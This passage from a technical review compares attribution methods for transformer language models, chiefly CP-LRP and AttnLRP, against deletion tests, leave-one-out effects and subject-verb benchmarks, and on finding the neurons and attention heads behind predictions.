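AtMan has the best overlap on Mixtral. Its maps are usually sparse, so few tokens outside the answer receive a positive score. GAE finds the answer almost as often as AttnLRP but also gives many other words a little relevance, which lowers its overlap.

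Higher overlap with the answer does not necessarily mean a more faithful map. To answer "In what country is Normandy located?", a model has to use "Normandy" as well as "France", so a faithful map marks both words, which lowers its overlap. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not rely on the answer alone and treat the results as a rough guide.

The same problem affects the comparison of the two LRP variants. In the Mixtral example with this question, CP-LRP gave its highest score to "Normandy", which counts as a miss. Misses like this could account for some of AttnLRP's 46-point lead on Mixtral, the largest gap between the variants in the benchmark. No deletion test supports this lead.

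### What removal does to the input

Halfway through a deletion test on a 512-token text, the model receives 256 ordinary tokens and 256 blanks. It wasn't trained on such inputs, so its output may change because the input is unfamiliar rather than because evidence is missing. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if the model was trained on inputs altered by an intervention and the scores predict that intervention's effects. By this definition, deletion tests on ordinary language models are not valid tests of faithfulness.

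That seems too strict for comparing methods, because all of them are tested on the same strange inputs. Subtracting the two curves also cancels damage that occurs in either deletion order, but not damage that depends on which tokens are missing. Removing punctuation, the first token or parts of a chat template can disrupt a model in ways that have little to do with evidence for its answer, so a method that happens to rank those tokens highly will score well.

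The choice of replacement can matter just as much. Achtibat and colleagues used zero vectors, Ali and colleagues used an "unknown" marker, and others block all attention to the token. These methods can give very different results, as the two-token example shows. In a model without biases, a zero vector produces a zero key and a zero value. Its attention logit is then 0 rather than minus infinity, so the zeroed token still receives some attention.

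| Treatment | Output without token A | Output without token B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Blocked attention | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The original output is 3.5. Replacing token B with a zero vector lowers the output, but blocking attention to B raises it. A method that gives B a positive score is therefore correct when B is deleted by zeroing its vector, but not when it is deleted by blocking attention.

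Using zero vectors in the deletion test probably favors the LRP methods over AtMan. LRP's rules for linear layers and products also take zero as the baseline, so the test measures something close to what LRP estimates, while AtMan estimates the effect of reduced attention. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) advises comparing deletion scores only under identical perturbations. That makes a comparison consistent, but a different replacement could still change which method scores best.

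Deletion tests are also less reliable when many words have equal or similar relevance scores, because a little noise can change their order. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) proposes a method that spreads relevance over many words in this way. On Llama, the method came second in deletion and did slightly worse in insertion, but it did better on the study's own measures, which do not depend on order alone. Noise among similar scores is a plausible explanation for the weaker results, but it comes from the method's own developers.

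Most of these comparisons were run by the developers of the methods being tested. Ali and colleagues tested CP-LRP, Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP, and the results for positional-aware LRP also come from its developers. The results may still be correct, but each group chose the models, what replaced the deleted tokens or patches, and the settings for competing methods.

### Tests on newer language models

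Since 2025, several groups that did not develop AttnLRP have tested it on newer models. Most were promoting their own methods, so their results are independent evidence of how AttnLRP compares with older methods, but not of how it compares with theirs.

*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.1-8B and 350 SQuAD questions. It removed tokens by blocking attention to them and measured how much of the original answer's wording remained. As in Achtibat and colleagues' test, the score is the difference between the two removal orders. The second column below measures how well each method ranks the answer's tokens above the rest of the passage.

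| Method | Deletion score | Ranking of answer tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | −0.006 | 0.113 |
| AtMan | 0.055 | 0.315 |
| Rollout | 0.082 | 0.147 |
| MACS | 0.315 | 0.601 |
| AttnLRP | 0.323 | 0.565 |

AttnLRP's lead over AtMan and rollout therefore holds on a newer model and with a different way of removing tokens. AtMan's weaker result is surprising because AtMan, like the test, works by reducing attention. It may do worse because it suppresses one token at a time, while the test removes many together. If a passage states the answer twice, suppressing either mention alone has little effect, so AtMan gives both a low score.

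MACS is the study's own method, and its tie with AttnLRP complicates the case against attention maps. It uses no gradients or value vectors. For each input token, it takes the strongest attention weight from any head in each layer, adds a floor so that one weak layer cannot erase the score, and multiplies the results across layers. Rollout fails on the same maps, so much of its failure must come from averaging the heads and summing over all paths. The task suits attention-based methods, though, because the model mostly has to find a phrase and copy it. In Achtibat and colleagues' benchmark, AtMan and an attention-based version of Grad-CAM also did much better on questions of this kind than on movie reviews.

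*Noiser* (2025) also provides evidence against plain attention maps, though it tests no LRP method. It covers six models from the Qwen2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. On LongRA, a test of links between distant words, the faithfulness scores for Llama 3 8B were 1.08 for last-layer attention, 1.23 for rollout, 2.08 for gradient × input and 4.22 for occlusion, which removes one token at a time. The averages over all six models are less reliable because eight of the ten methods have the same score, to four decimals, for both sizes of Gemma, which looks like a copying error.

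The least favourable results for AttnLRP come from *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026), which tested seven methods on Qwen3-8B with 1,243 examples of retrieval, multi-step reasoning and mathematics. The study explained the model's entire response, including its written reasoning, and deleted prompt tokens by replacing them with the end-of-sequence token. Its main measure, RISE, is the area under a normalized curve when the most relevant tokens are deleted first, so lower is better.

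| Task | Perturbation | Information Flow Routes | AttnLRP | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving four values | 0.186 | 0.073 | 0.193 | 0.059 |
| Tracking a variable over six steps | 0.458 | 0.125 | 0.338 | 0.111 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 0.133 | 0.075 | 0.155 | 0.028 |
| MATH | 0.380 | 0.354 | 0.368 | 0.232 |

DeltaTrace has an advantage because it uses the same replacement as the test. It runs the model on the original prompt and on the prompt with end-of-sequence tokens substituted, then divides the difference between the two outputs among the tokens. That does not explain why Information Flow Routes, an older method that follows the largest contributions from token to token, beat AttnLRP on all 13 tasks. AttnLRP also did worse than simple perturbation on six of them.

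The gap was wider still on a variant of the measure that also takes the sizes of the scores into account. For tracking a variable over six steps, AttnLRP scored 0.572 and Information Flow Routes 0.173. The length of the responses may be part of the reason. When a model reasons before it answers, much of the relevance for the later words goes to earlier words of the response, but the test ranks only the words in the prompt. AttnLRP was also built and tested for explaining one output at a time. The study reports only one of the two curves, and the choice of curve made a large difference in the vision results above. Still, AttnLRP's scores on short answers don't carry over to long reasoning without further work.

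Of these groups, only Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did not include a method of their own in the comparison. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, they investigated why Qwen3 models make mistakes on standard benchmarks. They scored each input token by its contribution to the difference between the logits of the wrong output token and a correct alternative, then masked the highest-scoring input tokens until the model no longer chose the wrong output.

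| Method | Tokens masked, on average | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

In one case, the prompt asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas, and the model wrote a comma anyway. Both LRP methods gave high scores to "not allowed" and "commas", while the gradient method highlighted "Japan" and "Shakespearean".

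Tan and colleagues consider the two LRP variants comparable for this purpose, and a gap of 0.3 tokens over 60 cases supports that. The cases were unusually clear, since only 17 to 41 percent of failures, depending on the benchmark, had an identifiable wrong token and an alternative that corrected the model's output. The test stops as soon as the prediction changes, so it measures only the top few tokens of each map. It also lacks a random-order control, which matters because masking almost any important word of a short prompt might change the next token.

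## Comparing the scores with leave-one-out effects and known answers

Deletion tests check only the order of the scores. Two studies from 2025 evaluated the scores in other ways, and AttnLRP's lead over CP-LRP was not consistent in either. One, by You and colleagues, compared the scores with the effects of removing one token at a time. The other, by Arras and colleagues, used sentences in which grammar determines which word should matter.

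### AttnLRP depends on the order of multiplication

Two networks that return the same output for every input should get the same explanation, a requirement called implementation invariance. Leave-one-out scores always meet it because they depend only on the model's outputs, but LRP also uses intermediate results and can violate it. Earlier work had found violations in networks that arrange their ReLUs differently and in networks with batch normalization, a layer common in older image models. You et al. prove that AttnLRP's rule for products, which splits relevance equally between the factors, also causes a violation.

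When relevance is split equally between the two factors of each multiplication, the scores can depend on the order of multiplication. For example, the product $x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4 equals 24. If the network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, then $x_3$ receives 12, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ receive 6 each. If it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, then $x_1$ receives 12, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ receive 6 each.

| Scores | $x_1 = 2$ | $x_2 = 3$ | $x_3 = 4$ | Sum |
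|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP on $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| AttnLRP on $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

Setting any factor to zero removes the whole output, so the leave-one-out scores add up to three times the output. No conserving method can match their size, but it could match their proportions by treating the product as one operation and giving each factor 8. CP-LRP gives all 24 to the factor chosen as the signal, so how the factors are grouped does not matter as long as that choice stays the same.

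To test this on a trained model, You et al. used linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. The attention output is then a product of three matrices, which can be grouped as $(QK^\top)V$ or $Q(K^\top V)$ with the same result. They built a one-layer network for each grouping, using the same weights, and both classified about 85 percent of handwritten digits correctly. AttnLRP's pixel scores for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79.

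The rules explain why the agreement is only partial. Let $r_Q$, $r_K$ and $r_V$ be a pixel's gradient × input scores through the queries, keys and values. With ε = 0, AttnLRP gives

$$R_{(QK^\top)V} = \tfrac14 r_Q + \tfrac14 r_K + \tfrac12 r_V, \qquad R_{Q(K^\top V)} = \tfrac12 r_Q + \tfrac14 r_K + \tfrac14 r_V.$$

The two maps differ by a quarter of the difference between $r_V$ and $r_Q$.

Neither map matched the leave-one-out scores, with correlations of 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual input, gave identical scores for the two networks, but those scores had a correlation of −0.37 with the leave-one-out scores. Implementation invariance therefore doesn't guarantee that a method's scores match leave-one-out effects.

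You et al. suggest propagating relevance through a larger block of attention in one step, as earlier researchers did when they merged batch normalization into the neighbouring convolution. They did not build or test such a rule. For linear attention, the obvious version would give each of the three routes a third of the relevance. Integrated gradients from an all-zero image gives the same proportions in a network of this form without biases, so the integrated gradients result of −0.37 is not encouraging for this rule.

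In standard attention, the softmax sits between the two products and prevents regrouping, so the digit experiment does not carry over directly. Other parts of current models do multiply three computed quantities. In a mixture-of-experts layer with gated experts, the output is a routing weight times a gate times a second branch. AttnLRP gives the routing weight half of the relevance if the code applies it last, but a quarter if the code multiplies it into the gate first, although the predictions are the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* accordingly describes LRP as implementation-invariant only for standard rules on specific families of architectures.

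### Agreement with leave-one-out scores on BERT

An earlier section reported how CP-LRP and AttnLRP scores correlate with leave-one-out scores for movie reviews on BERT. You et al. removed each token by masking it in attention. They also tested other methods and ran a deletion test on the same models. The deletion columns give the difference between the two removal orders, and higher values are better in every column.

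| Method | Short reviews: correlation | Short reviews: deletion | Long reviews: correlation | Long reviews: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

You et al. suggest that CP-LRP loses its advantage in correlation on the long reviews because words in longer texts are more strongly related to one another. Both LRP variants did much better than rollout and integrated gradients on every measure.

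You and colleagues scaled each set of scores to sum to 1 before calculating the correlations, which could have distorted the results. Dividing scores by their sum reverses the sign of a correlation if the sum is negative and leaves the correlation unchanged if the sum is positive. If one method's scores had negative sums more often than another's, its average correlation would be misleading. Repeating the calculation without the scaling would show whether this happened.

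### Two proposed errors in the softmax rule

You and colleagues attribute AttnLRP's weaker correlation to two errors in the softmax rule, both discussed earlier. Structural bias does not affect AttnLRP when the logits are zero. Linearization error should be worst when the logits are large but similar, because the local derivative then carries little information. A variation on the two-token example shows that there is a problem with such logits, though not quite the one they describe. If both tokens have the same logit and the values stay at 4 and 2, the weights are 0.5 each and the output is 3.

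| Scores | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, attention blocked | 1 | −1 |
| CP-LRP | 2 | 1 |
| AttnLRP, both logits equal to 1 | 1.125 | 0.375 |
| AttnLRP, both logits equal to 10 | 2.25 | −0.75 |

The AttnLRP scores combine each token's value and key. Raising both logits from 1 to 10 changes neither the attention weights nor the leave-one-out scores, but it doubles AttnLRP's score for token A and reverses the sign of its score for token B. The softmax derivative is the same in both cases, but the scores change because the rule multiplies it by the logit, whose overall level does not affect the output. With logits of 10, AttnLRP gets token B's sign right and CP-LRP gets it wrong, so large, similar logits do not always favour CP-LRP.

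To locate the error in BERT, You and colleagues replaced AttnLRP's treatment of attention with CP-LRP's in some of the 12 layers.

| Layers with frozen weights | Short: correlation | Short: deletion | Long: correlation | Long: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| 1–6 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 6.37 |
| 7–12 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 6.73 |
| 11–12 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 6.67 |
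| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On the short reviews, freezing only the last six layers gave a slightly higher correlation than freezing all of them. No single layer accounts for the gain. Freezing layer 10 alone, the best single layer, raised the correlation to 0.32. Layer 6 is also described as a single-layer peak in the paper's text, but the correlation there is only 0.24 in the full results. The peak marked at 6 in the paper's graph is on the curve for freezing the last six layers together.

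On the long reviews, freezing the first seven to nine layers raised the correlation to 0.30, while freezing the last two lowered it to 0.20. These results do not support the conclusion that the error lies in the middle and later layers. They also conflict with the deletion test, where freezing the last two layers produced most of CP-LRP's improvement.

### Leave-one-out as a yardstick

You et al. treat leave-one-out scores as the ground truth. In a deletion test on the long reviews, however, removing tokens in leave-one-out order scored 3.14, far worse than removing them in the order given by CP-LRP (6.75) or AttnLRP (6.36). If leave-one-out scores were the best guide to which tokens matter, they should have done at least as well as LRP. Part of this gap comes from the setup, because the test removed blocks of 16 tokens, while the leave-one-out scores measured the effect of removing one token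 at a time.

The short reviews have no such mismatch, and on them leave-one-out (0.78) only roughly matched CP-LRP (0.79) and AttnLRP (0.83). These differences are too small to rank the methods. Freezing layers 2 to 12 gave 0.98, and also freezing layer 1 lowered the result to 0.79, a larger change than the gaps between the methods.

Redundancy is a likely reason for both the poor result on long reviews and AtMan's weak results. If a review contains both "dull" and "boring" and either word is enough for a negative prediction, both get leave-one-out scores near zero. LRP can divide the credit between them because it traces each word's contribution while both are present.

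Removing a token also changes how much attention the remaining tokens get. The table compares the scores for the original two-token example, with logits of $\ln 3$ and 0.

| Scores | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, attention blocked | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Leave-one-out, vector set to zero | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| CP-LRP | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| AttnLRP | 1.6 | 0.25 |

You et al. blocked attention, so the positive scores for token B would count as LRP errors in their correlation, even though CP-LRP's score of 0.5 is what B added to the weighted sum. With zero vectors as the replacement, the signs would agree.

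The effects of removing single words also vary a lot between models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) measures how well removal effects agree between models on yes/no questions, to test whether explanations of open language models can stand in for explanations of closed ones. The median agreement was 0.451 for removing whole sentences and 0.168 for removing single words. Most of the drop came from disagreement about the direction of the effect. This suggests that a comparison with sentence-level removal would be a useful addition to You and colleagues' test, though it does not prove that the scores are noisy, because models may legitimately rely on different words.

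LRP scores can closely track the effects of removing an input when the model relies heavily on that input and nothing else can replace it. In *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) studied a transformer that predicts how cells respond when one gene is altered. Removing the input that identifies the altered gene reduced the correlation between predicted and actual responses from 0.506 to 0.035. LRP scores for this input had a rank correlation of 0.814 with the changes in output caused by removing it.

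In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) present a more direct way to predict removal effects. They removed tokens from example inputs and trained a method to predict the effects from the attention weights of individual heads. It performed about as well as methods that need many removals for each new input, with much less computation. Unlike LRP, it must be trained first.

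### The verb's subject as a known answer

A test with a known answer does not require removing any input. In the subject-verb sentences that Arras and colleagues used, such as "The keys to the cabinet are", the subject ("keys") should receive the highest score.

Arras and colleagues started from 29,985 Wikipedia sentences that other researchers had selected because a noun of the opposite number stands between subject and verb, as "cabinet" does here. A grammar parser identified the subjects. Removing unclear cases left 28,786 sentences, and checks on how each model splits words into tokens reduced this to about 28,500 per model. The models chose the right verb form in 92 to 97 percent of the sentences, and the researchers scored the explanations only for these correct predictions.

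Careful labelling made a large difference. Ferrando and colleagues, who introduced the method ALTI-Logit in 2023, had built a similar test but marked the first subject in each sentence as the answer, even if it belonged to another verb. They reported a score of about 0.60 for their own method on GPT-2. With the correct subjects, Arras and colleagues measured 0.81. (The score is the average of 1 divided by the subject's rank, so 1 would mean that the subject always came first.)

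### How ALTI-Logit works

ALTI-Logit uses the residual connections. The vector from which a model predicts the next word is the sum of the last token's embedding and everything that the attention and feed-forward layers added at that position:

$$x_T^{L} = x_T^{0} + \sum_l \left(\text{attention}_T^{\,l} + \text{FFN}_T^{\,l}\right).$$

When the final normalization scale is held constant, the logit is a linear function of this sum, so each layer's direct contribution can be calculated separately. The method then divides each attention contribution among the positions that supplied the values, holding the attention weights constant as well.

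The vector at a position already contains information from other tokens. ALTI-Logit therefore estimates what proportion of each vector came from each token in every layer and multiplies these proportions across layers, as rollout does with attention weights. Suppose attention in the last layer adds 1 to the score from the position of "keys" and 2 from the position of "cabinet". If 60 percent of the vector at "cabinet" comes from "keys", then "keys" receives 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.2 and "cabinet" receives the remaining 0.8.

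The feed-forward contributions are not distributed among the tokens. If the last feed-forward network adds 1.5 to the logit, no token receives any of it, whereas CP-LRP would trace the 1.5 back through the network to the tokens. Apart from biases, the logit equals the sum of the token scores and the feed-forward contributions.

Arras and colleagues extended ALTI-Logit to handle Llama's normalization and shared keys. They did not adapt it to BERT, which would require substantially redesigning the method because BERT normalizes after each sublayer instead of before.

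### Results by model family

The table shows how often one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject. "Gradient" uses the size of the gradient without multiplying by the input.

| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 86.7% | 88.5% | 69.0% | 61.4% |
| CP-LRP | 68.8% | 56.0% | 73.8% | 82.3% | 69.0% | 74.7% |
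| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 64.1% | 70.5% | 77.9% | 88.4% | 88.5% |
| Gradient | 77.5% | 55.5% | 59.2% | 57.9% | 28.3% | 27.5% |
| Gradient × input | 29.2% | 21.2% | 26.2% | 32.1% | 36.5% | 37.7% |
| Random | 8.0% | 8.0% | 27.7% | 27.7% | 24.1% | 24.1% |

AttnLRP is clearly best on Llama, and ALTI-Logit is best on GPT-2. The plain gradient ties with AttnLRP on BERT-base but is barely better than chance on Llama. A result from one model family is therefore weak evidence about another. This is also a reason for caution about the experiments by You and colleagues, whose only pretrained model was BERT.

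The choice of measure also affects the ranking of the methods on GPT-2. ALTI-Logit most often ranked the subject near the top, but CP-LRP placed a slightly larger share of its positive relevance on the subject (36.7 percent against 34.2 percent on the small model). Even AttnLRP on Llama-3.2-1B placed only 38.7 percent on the subject.

Another measure counted a token as correct if its score was positive inside the subject and zero or negative everywhere else. Random scores got 50 percent, while AttnLRP got 33 to 41 percent. Arras and colleagues conclude that the measure's assumption is wrong, because words outside the subject can also support the right verb form. For instance, "these" in "These keys to the cabinet" is also plural.

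The same objection applies to the whole benchmark, though less strongly. Grammar determines which word *should* settle the verb form, but the model may have used another. If a model relied on "these", a faithful explanation would rank "these" first, and the benchmark could count that as a miss. The intervening nouns rule out some shortcuts, such as matching the verb to the nearest noun, but they don't rule out relying on "these".

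A known answer can mislead even more when the model has learned its task poorly. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues trained their cell model on simulated data, so they knew which genes regulate which. LRP scores for the input genes matched the direct links only modestly and hardly reflected whether a link raised or lowered expression. Masking the genes did no better. Since both methods did poorly, the most likely explanation is that the model did not rely on these inputs as the known links would suggest.

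### Why the families might differ

Arras and colleagues could not explain the differences between model families, because most components of the models are similar. Gated feed-forward layers may account for part of the gap on Llama. The two LRP variants differ only in attention on BERT and GPT-2, which have no such layers, but on Llama they can also differ in how they treat the gates. Achtibat and colleagues had already found that splitting relevance equally between the gate and the signal it multiplies, instead of treating the gate as a constant, improved the scores on Llama 2.

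Evidence from other models fits this account. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ran deletion tests on models trained or adapted for cell data. AttnLRP's attention rules did better than frozen attention weights on Pythia-410M (1.28 against 1.20) and scGPT (5.14 against 4.95), but worse on Gemma2-2B (0.95 against 1.09), which has gated layers. For Gemma, they combined frozen attention weights with an equal split at the gates. Arras and colleagues' benchmark did not include this combination, and testing it on Llama would separate the effect of the gates from that of attention.

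The gates cannot explain why AttnLRP beats CP-LRP on BERT but not on GPT-2, but special tokens might. BERT's input includes markers for the start and end of the text, and Llama's begins with a start-of-text marker, while GPT-2 normally gets no marker. ALTI-Logit gave Llama's marker high scores, as did CP-LRP in Achtibat and colleagues' Llama 2 example. If a marker takes one of the top two places, only one is left for the subject. But GPT-2's first word can also attract a lot of attention, which could have a similar effect. Repeating the count without the markers would be an easy way to test this explanation.

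Position vectors are a weaker explanation for why the two LRP variants rank in opposite orders on BERT and GPT-2, because both models add these vectors to the input embeddings. Ignoring them does lose relevance, as *Revisiting LRP* proves.

How much the LRP variants differ also depends on the task. Qwen3 has gated layers like Llama's, but Tan and colleagues found little difference between the variants when they diagnosed its errors. The ten highest-scoring content tokens held 52 percent of the total relevance under AttnLRP and 51 percent under CP-LRP. On the subject-verb sentences, AttnLRP's maps for Llama were much more concentrated on the subject than CP-LRP's. On the 1B model, the subject held 38.7 percent of the positive relevance under AttnLRP and 22.1 percent under CP-LRP.

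## Finding the neurons and attention heads behind a prediction

The backward pass that scores the input tokens also gives a relevance score to every neuron and attention head it passes through. These scores suggest which parts of the model produced a prediction, and researchers can test this by switching those parts off or changing their values.

### Scoring a unit and checking the score

A unit's relevance is its activation times the modified gradient that reaches it. For a feed-forward neuron $n$ with activation $h_{tn}$ at token position $t$, and for a head with output components $o_{tp}$, the totals are

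$$R_n = \sum_t h_{tn}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_{tn}}, \qquad R_{\text{head}} = \sum_t\sum_p o_{tp}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial o_{tp}}.$$

The head's output here is the vector before the matrix $W_O$ combines the heads. Within a layer, CP-LRP and AttnLRP differ only in how they propagate relevance below this point, so any difference in the relevance they assign to a head's output comes from the layers above. CP-LRP gives no relevance to queries and keys, so only AttnLRP can score those parts of a head.

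Adding up the relevance of every head in one layer gives the relevance that passes through that layer's attention. The rest of the logit bypasses it along the residual connection. Adding totals from different layers can count the same relevance twice, because relevance that passes through a head in layer 10 may also pass through one in layer 5. Averaging over many prompts can hide heads that matter, since a head with a relevance of 2 on one prompt and −2 on the next averages zero.

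The simplest way to check a unit's relevance is to set its activation to zero and run the model again. Relevance predicts the resulting drop in the score if the coefficient that multiplies the activation stays the same. Activation patching instead replaces the unit's activation with its value on a different prompt, so it measures the effect of the difference between the two activations. Patching a neuron that is equally active on both prompts therefore changes nothing, even if its relevance is high.

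### Ranking translation heads

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) used LRP to rank the 48 encoder heads of models that translated English into Russian, German and French. They used the rules of Ding and colleagues, with no separate rule for the softmax. For each generated word, they propagated relevance back from the highest logit, added up the relevance in each head's output and normalized the totals within the layer. They then averaged the results over a set of sentences. Because of the normalization, even a layer whose attention contributes little has a top head.

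A few heads in each layer received much more relevance than the others. Most of these put a large share of their attention on a single token, often a neighbouring word or one with a particular grammatical relation. The head with the most relevance in the first layer spread its attention more widely and tended to point to rare words. In the model trained on film subtitles, it pointed to the rarest word of a sentence in 66 percent of the cases tested.

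To check the ranking, Voita and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a learned gate and continued training with a penalty on the number of open gates. The subtitle model lost only 0.25 points of BLEU, a 100-point measure of translation quality, when it kept 4 of its 48 heads. The heads with recognizable roles were removed last. This fits the LRP ranking, but the learned gates determined which heads were removed, so the experiment does not test the ranking head by head. Some heads also took on new roles during the extra training, so the remaining heads do not reliably show what each head did in the original model.

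### The "Arctic" neuron

Achtibat and colleagues studied single neurons rather than attention heads in Phi-1.5, a small language model. Given "The ice bear lives in the", the model predicts "Arctic". They used AttnLRP to rank the feed-forward neurons by their relevance to this prediction, and neuron 3948 in layer 17 stood out.

Two further steps suggest what such a neuron does. When it is active, the feed-forward layer adds one row of its second weight matrix to the token's vector. Multiplying this row by the model's output matrix shows which words the neuron makes more likely. For neuron 3948, these included "freezing" (1.07), "Arctic" (0.76) and "skiing" (0.55). The second step is to collect the texts that activate the neuron most and use AttnLRP to explain its activation instead of a logit. The texts collected from Wikipedia summaries were about cold weather, and AttnLRP assigned high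 relevance to the words for low temperatures.

The same procedure, applied to "Children love to eat sugar and", identified neuron 5687 in layer 18, which promotes words about sweets. Achtibat and colleagues then switched off the cold neuron and strongly amplified the sweets neuron, and the model continued "Ice bears live in the" with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". Amplifying a third neuron, associated with dryness and sand, changed the continuation to "desert".

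These edits show that the neurons can influence the output in the direction their weights suggest, but they are weak evidence that AttnLRP found the neurons responsible for "Arctic". Strongly amplifying any neuron that favours words about sweets might produce a candy store, regardless of how the neuron was found. The candy-store edit also changed two neurons at once, so it cannot show how much the cold neuron contributed. A proper test would switch off the top-ranked neurons for many prompts and compare the effect with that of switching off neurons chosen at random, by activation or by plain gradients.

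### Approximating activation patching

*RelP* makes a comparison of this kind. It takes attribution patching, the gradient-based estimate of a patch's effect, and swaps the gradient for the LRP coefficient $\rho_n$, the factor that turns an activation into relevance:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (n_{\text{patch}} - n_{\text{original}})\cdot\rho_n.$$

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested both estimates on sentences made by filling in names and nouns in templates such as "Then, B and A went to the PLACE. B gave an OBJECT to A". The patch prompt swaps the two people. The output is the difference between the two names' logits, and the table gives the correlation between the estimated and measured effects.

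| Model | Feed-forward outputs: gradient / LRP | Attention outputs: gradient / LRP | Residual stream: gradient / LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.753 / 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.740 / 0.853 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.391 / 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.395 / 0.569 | 0.230 / 0.549 |

Across all eight models in the study, LRP did better in 23 of 24 comparisons. Its correlations were lowest on Qwen2-7B, the largest model, so the near-perfect results on GPT-2 may not hold for larger models.

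The paper's overview of its rules includes frozen attention weights, but its appendix shows that no experiment used them and attention kept its ordinary gradients. The GPT-2 Large result, described earlier as using both frozen terms, therefore used only the frozen normalization scale and a rule for activation functions. It supports those two rules but doesn't test CP-LRP's treatment of attention.

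Ordinary gradients count products twice, but they can still accurately predict the effect of a small patch. Suppose both factors of 2 × 2 fall by a tenth, to 1.8. The product drops by 0.76. The full gradient predicts a drop of 0.8, while the halved gradient of AttnLRP predicts only 0.4. If both factors fall to zero, the product drops by 4. The halved gradient predicts this exactly, while the full gradient predicts 8. Halving is therefore better suited to removing a component than to changing it slightly. The experiments used halving only at the gates of Qwen2 and Gemma2.

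Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also looked for the circuits behind subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. A circuit is a small group of components that together produce a behaviour. They used features from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few parts that are easier to interpret. To check a circuit, they replaced everything outside it with average values and measured how much of the model's performance remained. About 100 features preserved most of the performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to preserve half. The circuits found with LRP were about as faithful as those found with integrated gradients, and LRP needed one backward pass instead of ten integration steps.

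### Which attention rule finds the right components

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes a backward pass that starts from the output vector of the predicted word. At every layer, a component's score is the dot product of its output with the propagated vector. The method uses AttnLRP's softmax rule and treats the normalization scale as constant. By default, it gives the value path a weight of 0.5 and the query and key paths 0.25 each, and it weights the two branches of each gate equally. AttnLRP uses the same weights, so with these defaults the experiments in effect test AttnLRP on heads and neurons.

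The main test ranks all heads and neurons, then measures the probability of the correct word with the top-ranked components set to zero, and again with only those components kept. The score is the area under the second curve minus the area under the first. On Llama-3.1-8B, relevance propagation scored 123.5 for factual prompts, compared with 81.4 for attribution patching and 92.8 for ranking heads by the size of their activation. On the task of identifying the recipient, ranking by activation size scored higher than relevance propagation, at 92.9 against 86.9. Scores can exceed 100 because removing components that lower the correct word's probability can raise it above its original value.

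Jantsch and colleagues also varied the weights. Giving all the weight to the value path is the same as freezing the attention weights, and giving it all to the ungated branch of the feed-forward layer is the same as freezing the gates. Their results therefore include frozen attention with an equal split at the gates, the combination missing from the subject-verb benchmark.

| Attention weights | Gates | Heads and neurons, recipient task | Input tokens, movie reviews |
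|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP rule | Equal split | 87.7 | 38.3 |
| Frozen | Equal split | 29.1 | 28.4 |
| AttnLRP rule | Frozen | 45.0 | 26.2 |
| Frozen | Frozen | 30.0 | 27.4 |

On this model, freezing either the attention weights or the gates lowers both scores substantially, and freezing both gives about the same scores as freezing attention alone. So the gates alone do not explain why AttnLRP beats CP-LRP here. But in the cell-data study described earlier, frozen attention with an equal split did better on Gemma2-2B, so the result may depend on the model or the task.

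Sending 90 percent of the feed-forward relevance through the gate, instead of splitting it equally, raised the score for heads and neurons to 153.4. A similar shift toward the gate slightly lowered the score for input tokens. A rule chosen for its heatmaps may therefore not be the best one for finding heads and neurons.

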